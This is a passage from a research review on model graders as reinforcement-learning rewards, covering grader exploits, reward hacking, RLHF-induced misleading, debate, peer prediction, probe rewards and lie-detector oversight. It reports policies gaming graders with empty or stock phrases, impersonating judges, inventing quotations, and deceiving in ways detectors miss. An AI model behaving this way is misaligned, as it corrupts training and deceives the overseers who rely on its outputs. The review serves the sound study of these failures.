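*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) instead gave the grader specific weaknesses on arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a weakness that worked only half the time. The paper concludes that overall error rates do not predict such outcomes, because they do not measure whether the errors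 follow a pattern the policy can learn.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards gave Llama models little or no gain. Good results from a Qwen model trained with a poor grader are therefore weak evidence that the grader was good enough.

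### Rewards for answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues found by accident that a language model grader can mark outputs correct even when they contain no answer. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B comparing each output with a reference answer, when the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and the grader marked about 90% of all outputs correct.

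The researchers then tested a range of graders on ten outputs with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The graders saw the question and the reference answer each time. The table sets the results beside each grader's accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary test of matching answers to references. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one output on any of five question sets:

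| Grader | Ordinary accuracy | Empty outputs accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A grader's accuracy on a standard test does not show how often it accepts empty outputs. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o scored almost the same on the standard test, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty outputs. Neither model is current, so the exact rates may not apply to newer graders.

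Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the answer they are supposed to grade. Removing the question from the prompt greatly reduced the errors, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

How much the weakness matters depends on the reward. On the question set that includes factual questions, GPT-4o accepted the answer "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time. If accepted answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, this empty phrase earns 0.29 on average, more than an honest "I don't know". If rejected answers earn −1 and abstentions earn 0, the phrase averages −0.42, so abstaining is better. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the phrase 67% of the time, so with that grader it averages 0.34 even with the penalty.

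A single successful training run does not show that a grader is safe. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on MATH problems ten times in another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the change became entrenched within about 170 steps.

### Long wrong answers and over-optimised rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a Qwen3 reasoning model partly on 10,000 factual questions, using GPT-4o to check its answers against references. They warn that weaker graders may mark very long wrong answers correct, which could lead the policy into reward hacking, but they give no error rates.

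The paper's results show why the grader used in testing matters too. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 18.9% to 28.3%, but GPT-4o graded that test with the same instructions it had used to grade answers during training. On AA-Omniscience, another factual test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was the grader, accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 18.6%. The gain may be smaller because the tests contain different questions, or because the model partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o in particular grades favorably.

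Over-optimisation occurs when training pushes a learned reward so far that the answers get worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model graders were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of mathematics answers but easier to exploit in training. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the reward from one fine-tuned grader in that study diverged from true accuracy at about step 450. The survey also cites Agrawal, Liu and Huang, who rewarded whole solutions using a model that scores reasoning steps. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

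Mahmoud and colleagues, also in the survey, observed this when medical answers were graded against a list of criteria. As training continued, a weak grader gave credit for more criteria, and the share of these new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader did not show this trend. Even so, graders who did not see the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Better grading could not fix criteria that rewarded the wrong things, and rewarding filler in long answers is a similar problem.

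Testing with a different grader does not always expose over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues trained policies against graders that reason before they judge, and the policies learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger grader the researchers used as the standard. One policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark this way.

The closest evidence on hallucination comes from Tong Chen and colleagues, who compared several rewards and found that using a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward slightly raised the share of incorrect claims in long answers.

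### A policy that checks its own claims

A developer can avoid using a separate grader by having the policy grade itself. But a model may prefer its own outputs, as Zhao and colleagues mention in their review of judging biases. This preference is not always a mistake, since a strong model's answer may be better. However, a grader with the same weights as the policy also has the same false beliefs. The self-grading model in *Soft-SVeRL*, described in the first section, gave itself rising rewards as its performance fell.

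*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination), which reduces this risk by having the policy check its answers against documents. The policy writes an answer, splits it into sentences and extracts the factual statements from each. A search program finds related Wikipedia passages, and the policy uses them to label each statement as correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

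For a statement with truth label *k* and informativeness rating *i*, the truth reward is

*α* × *f*(*k*) × |*g*(*i*)|

The function *f* is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, while *g* converts the rating into a weight, so an important error costs more than a trivial one. Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward:

*β* × log(*μ* + max(*ε*, sum of *g*(*i*) over its statements))

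The logarithm makes each additional statement worth less, and the constants *μ* and *ε* set the penalty for an uninformative sentence. This discourages the policy from avoiding errors by refusing or giving very short answers. The algorithm assigns the truth reward to the last token of each statement, so it can credit a true claim and penalize a false one in the same answer.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on new HotpotQA questions, SQuADv2 questions and biographies. A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the tests. Each cell shows the result before and after training:

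| Model and test | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Questions answered | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% | 65.2% → 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98% → 100% | 77.7% → 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% | 48.7% → 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% | 63.4% → 65.1% |
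| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuADv2 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97% → 96% | 81.3% → 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% | 46.7% → 52.3% |

Both models stated fewer incorrect facts in every test. Llama kept nearly all its correct facts or gained some, but Qwen lost 16–20% of its own in each test and answered fewer of the biography prompts. The grader belonged to the Qwen family and might have favoured Qwen's answers, but this bias is unlikely to explain the improvement because the share of correct facts rose more for Llama on two of the three tests.

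Self-grading could work here probably because the policy had documents and only had to check whether a passage supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The reward also applies to the answer's tokens and not to the judgements, so training does not directly reward lenient grading. It does reward making claims that the policy tends to wrongly grade as supported, and that weakness could grow during training.

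### Why agreement cannot catch a consistent error

Self-restraint training, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, relies on agreement among a model's own samples rather than on documents. This method suits facts the model has never learned, such as Kalai's birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates.

Agreement between a model's samples measures how concentrated its answers are, not whether they are true. If a model gives a particular date with probability *q*, another sample will match that date with probability *q*, whether or not the date is right. A model that gives the true date 90% of the time therefore agrees with itself as often as one that gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, and no rule that uses only the samples can distinguish the two.

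Training on agreement can then strengthen the error. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving one wrong date three times and five other wrong dates once each. A reward for matching the most common answer gives 1 to the three matching dates and 0 to the others. Under GRPO, the repeated date gets an advantage of 1.29 and the others get −0.77, so training makes only the repeated wrong date more likely, even though five of the eight rewards are correct.

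Researchers have measured this effect mainly in mathematics, using the majority answer in place of a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite Zuo and colleagues, who found that only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of individual rewards were correct, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong majority and so received no reward. This kind of training raised one model's accuracy on a small set of competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%.

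In a longer run on a larger training set, He and colleagues found that the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another such run, by Ye and colleagues, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. As a model's answers converge, agreement rises even if the answers are wrong.

For factual questions, agreement should therefore work best on obscure facts that the model guesses differently each time, and worst on misconceptions it has learned thoroughly. A grader that has documents to consult can at least find a passage that contradicts a misconception.

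### Did human feedback train models to mislead people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also usually relies on a learned grader. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against that model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, posted in 2024 and published at ICLR 2025) argued that this training can unintentionally teach a policy to convince people without being right. In its experiments on reading questions and programming tasks, RLHF made models more persuasive to human evaluators without making them more accurate.

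In the reading task, QuALITY, the policy is given a question about a long story and two possible answers, then picks one and argues for it. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found problems in the code while trying to build on the result, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward only how plausible the argument sounded. The code also truncated the policy's copy of the story, leaving 86–88% of examples without enough information to determine the answer.

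Fluri and colleagues used roughly the original set-up and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they found that their trained policies chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before choosing. The reward rose again, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. In their appendix, they give the increase in accuracy as 36% to 70% and do not explain the difference.

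The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. It said it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators often lack the time to check long documents. It stood by its claim that the experiment illustrates unintended deception, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

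That defence is partly reasonable, since people do judge answers without reading the sources. But it does not justify hiding most of the evidence from the policy, which then had no way to learn to answer correctly. Fluri and colleagues also point out that the paper did not mention either limit, so readers could not tell how much the result depended on them.

Fluri and colleagues overstate one conclusion of their re-examination when they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the new model or the new prompt must also have made a difference. They reran only one reading experiment, which used a general reward model, and did not repeat the programming experiments or the study with human evaluators. Their results cast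 doubt on the claim that RLHF made models better at misleading people, but do not refute it.

The clearest comparison is between the two runs with Llama 3.1, which differed only in access to the story. Accuracy passed 70% when both the policy and the reward model could read the story, but without it, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

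## Ways to make a model grader harder to fool

A grader is harder to fool when it can read the evidence, but many questions have no document that settles them, and searching for every claim during training is expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to strengthen the reward by having a critic attack each answer, scoring answers by how well they predict other models' answers, or training small classifiers on a model's internal activity.

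### Rewarding a critic for finding fault

In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict sets the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model grader sets the reward.)

One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acts as both solver and critic under different prompts. The solver writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The judge's weights stay fixed, and the reward does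 not use reference answers.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that they use only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model and discard the critic and any later turns. During training, the critic is rewarded only for votes against the solver, not for honesty. In Self-Disagreement, by contrast, the policy argues with itself and is then rewarded for a correct verdict on the argument.

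Debate relies on the critic's objections lowering the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers more than for right ones. Suppose a judge on its own accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so a right answer earns 0.35 more reward on average. If the objections cut these rates to 85% and 20%, the difference grows to 0.65, and the solver has a stronger incentive to be right. If they instead halve both rates, the difference shrinks to 0.175.

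In the experiment, they did. The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using reference answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate, whereas with the judge alone it peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

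The policy trained with the judge alone learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues did not see these tricks late in debate training, although the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

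The two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking.

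### When the critic fools the judge

The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A word limit prevents this outcome, but it also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

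Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and quibbled about the wording of problems. One prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often followed it early in training but rarely did later, because it got no reward for persuading the judge to accept a solution.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge was still more accurate with debate than on its own, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With a reply, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate under the normal judge.

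Kenton and colleagues had difficulty training a critic by rewarding it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. Another critic, which they trained with reference answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, learned to do so reasonably well. The policy could recognize errors, but it had trouble getting the judge to accept them.

Simpler remedies did worse. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it saw only one. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Critics that did not train alongside the solver performed about as well as the judge alone, or worse.

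Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. That experiment used easier problems, most of which its policy could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the policy by limiting the length of its reasoning. The evidence that debate reduces reward hacking is therefore promising but comes mainly from one set of experiments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that, even in theory, debate works only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, because two models that cooperated could easily fool the judge.

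I expect debate to help less with factual recall. If the solver invents a birthday, the critic usually can't supply the correct date either, because it has the same weights. It can object that the solver gives no evidence, but that objection applies equally to the true date, so the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the reports. It needs neither a reference answer nor a verdict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

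Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model (the target) was to give the answer it gave. It does this twice, once without help and once after reading another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

A source model scores well if its answer makes other models' answers easier to predict. Each model serves in turn as the source for every other model.

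Suppose the question is whether Kalai's birthday falls in spring or autumn. The expert has no idea, so it gives each season a probability of 0.5. It believes that each model is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. Two models then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the target says "autumn", the possible scores, using natural logarithms, are:

| Source's answer | Probability of "autumn" after reading it | Score |
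|---|---|---|
| "Autumn" | 0.68 | ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 |
| "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Spring" | 0.32 | ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 |

A source that is right 80% of the time and reports honestly scores 0.07 on average. If it always gives the opposite of what it believes, it averages −0.21. Abstaining scores 0, so if the expert keeps treating every answer as 80% reliable, a source should answer only when it is more than about 65% confident.

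In practice, the expert reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, then assigns a probability to the full text of the target's new answer. It does not calculate from known error rates. The target's answers were typically 300–1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the score depends far more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

### What the guarantee covers

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model can raise its expected score by lying while all the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all models and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is.

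A second theorem drops that requirement. The models' beliefs may differ, but they must come from the same distribution, the differences must have a limit, and the pool must be large. For a question with four possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formula gives about 720 participants and 720 experts, even if its two limits on the models' beliefs add up to only 1. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Smaller pools may still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

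Honesty here means that a model reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose three of four models have learned from the same mistaken web page that the birthday is in spring, and the fourth correctly says "autumn". With the probabilities above, each wrong answer scores 0.06 on average, because it predicts two of the three other answers, while the right answer averages −0.45. Training on these scores would favour the wrong answer, much as training on majority votes does.

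The equilibrium is not unique either. If every model swapped the two seasons and the expert expected this, all the scores would stay the same.

Qiu and colleagues tested a related case by telling one, two or three of four Llama models to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With an expert of only 360 million parameters, the honest models generally scored higher, though the results were mixed when three models deceived. Shared misconceptions could be harder to handle, because models with the same misconception all give the same false answer, while models told to lie may invent different ones.

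The results by subject are consistent with this. Across mathematics topics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs may differ less in science and mathematics.

### Undoing deception with a tiny expert

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama answer each question, one of them told to deceive, and used a 135-million-parameter expert to score the answers. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to make 120,000 pairs for DPO training.

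This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge rate the answers directly, even though the judge was about 50 times the size of the expert. But the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deception that researchers put into a model, but not that it reduces the model's honest errors.

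Peer prediction also worked best with weak experts. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Asking the larger model to rate answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. A developer with a fairly capable grader may therefore do better to have it rate answers directly, unless the policy is much stronger than the grader or likely to deceive it.

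### Rewarding corrections with probes

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, can contain signs that a claim is false even when the model states it confidently. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect these signs. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to set rewards for Gemma 3 12B. The team works at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

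A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels for the probes. It extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's long answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, and checked them with web searches. It marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract unsupported claims.

Four probes learned to imitate these judgements. One finds claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When that estimate reaches 70%, a new prompt asks the policy to stand by the claim, correct it or retract it. The last two probes grade the response, one for corrections and the other for retractions. If the response passes checks for clarity and detail, its reward is:

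| Response to a flagged claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correction | 0.1 to 0.95, depending on the probe |
| Retraction | About 0.07 to 0.62, depending on the probe |
| Standing by the claim | 0 |

Corrections can earn more than retractions because they are harder to get right. An adjustable deduction from the retraction score steers the policy towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions. An unreadable response earns −0.2.

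### Where the 58% reduction came from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new prompts. In this test, the system inserted each correction or retraction into the answer while the policy was still writing, after choosing the best of 32 candidates with the help of the probes. The policy then continued from the corrected text. Averages over three runs show where the reduction came from:

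| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model without any review | 15.8 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| After also counting what the corrections fixed and broke | 7.4 |

Better first answers account for 10 of the 58 points. These answers contained about as many claims as before, so the gain did not come from saying less. Another 35 points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed. A correction can stop the policy from building on an error, and it may also make the policy more careful, since answers with insertions contained about 7% fewer claims. The corrections themselves contributed the remaining 13 points.

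Part of this reduction requires no training with rewards. When the original Gemma model reviewed its own claims under the same monitoring system, hallucinations fell by about 31%. After Gemma learned by imitation from the data used to train the reward probes, the reduction was 39% in a single run. Reinforcement learning increased the reduction to about 57% without the 32 candidates.

The reward is also clearly flawed because it gives the policy no reason to stand by a true claim that the probe flagged by mistake. Standing by a flagged claim earns 0, while even a correction that the probe rates very poorly earns 0.1 if it passes the other checks. The policy stood by 29–44% of these true claims before training and almost none afterwards, which damaged about one true claim per answer. The 58% figure already counts these as new errors, but a user might mind losing a true claim more than the average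 suggests.

In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction or retraction derailed the rest of the text. For example, when asked about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy at one point retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

### Whether training spoils the probe

When a probe's output is used as a reward, training could teach the policy to hide the signs the probe detects. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy reads the policy's text, so changes in the policy's activations can't affect the score. The policy can still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

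Over 360 training steps, the policy did not seem to learn to fool the reward probes. In separate checks by Gemini, the share of hallucinations caught by the probes that the policy successfully corrected rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it successfully retracted rose from 13% to 36%. The reward probes also chose between candidates just as well using the trained policy's activations as using the frozen copy's. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, attributes this to behaviour being far easier to change than internal representations.

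The monitoring probes caught 62% of hallucinations in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's when no corrections were inserted. When corrections were inserted, the probes caught 56% in the trained model's answers, possibly because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

This is encouraging, but longer training might still lead the policy to exploit the probes, as Prasad and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini also used the same tools to supply the labels and grade the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would also score well. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

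Prasad and colleagues used probes, which cost less than a model grader and chose better responses than Gemma's own written ratings did. They spent about $3,800 on probe rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When the untrained Gemma wrote 256 candidate responses to each hallucination, choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, compared with 22% when choosing with Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training against those ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

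### Using a lie detector to choose examples

A probe can also influence training less directly, by flagging answers for closer inspection when reviewers choose between them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced this approach. Some of the trained models became honest, while others kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, how far training let the policy move from its starting point, and how freely the policy could explore.

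*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. Each example contains background information, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. When an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive response denies it.

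A lie detector learns from labelled examples, then checks the responses that will train the policy. A simulated cheap reviewer, which prefers a convincing lie to the truth, scores the responses that pass. A simulated expensive reviewer, which recognizes lies, scores the responses that the detector flags. A truthful response gets 1 point, a lie that passes gets 2, and a flagged lie gets −1. The reviewers probably prefer the response with the higher score. A reward model learns these preferences, and the policy trains against it.

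A lie scores 2 points if it passes and −1 if the detector catches it, so if the detector catches a share *d* of lies, a lie averages 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* points. This is 0.2 at a catch rate of 60% and −0.97 at 99%, and the truth scores better on average at both rates. But a lie that passes still scores higher than the truth, so the method assumes that the policy will not learn to tell which lies will pass.

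With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was weaker with less sensitive detectors and noisier in the Qwen family. Larger models had better detectors and were more honest before reinforcement learning began, so the improvement does not come from the detector alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran few experiments at the largest size.

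Penalizing every flagged response, without the expensive reviewer, worked about as well. False alarms then matter more, because each one penalizes a truthful response. They were rare when the detector had been trained on data similar to what it checked. But an 8-billion-parameter model's detector, trained on other models' responses and then used on the policy's own, flagged more than half of truthful responses at its most sensitive settings.

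The trained policies also developed stylistic habits. Llama models opened with stock phrases and closed with offers of help, and the smallest Qwen model began nearly all its responses with the same apologetic phrase. Many of those responses were truthful, so the policy seems to have learned to use a style that earned reward regardless of content.

These experiments count a response as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation. A lie detector, like a confession, may therefore miss a wrong date that the model learned as correct.

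### Where true labels are still needed

The four methods differ in how much they rely on someone knowing the truth:

| Method | True labels used in training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | None | Mathematics |
| Peer prediction | None | Questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics and general knowledge |
| Probes as rewards | About 5 million claims checked by Gemini with web search, plus graded corrections | Long factual answers |
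| Lie detectors | Labelled truthful and deceptive responses, and usually an expensive reviewer | Responses that contradict the conversation |

Debate still depends partly on labels. Kenton and colleagues chose a word limit and other settings using problems with reference answers, which let them see when accuracy fell. A developer working on questions without answers would have to hope that the same settings worked there. Peer prediction also has a hidden requirement, because the pool must include enough models that do not share the same false belief.

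Only the probes have clearly reduced factual hallucination, and they needed the most labels. Those labels came from the kind of web searches used to score long answers claim by claim. With probes, such checking takes little enough compute to use at every training step, but the probes can't learn to recognize errors that the searches consistently missed.
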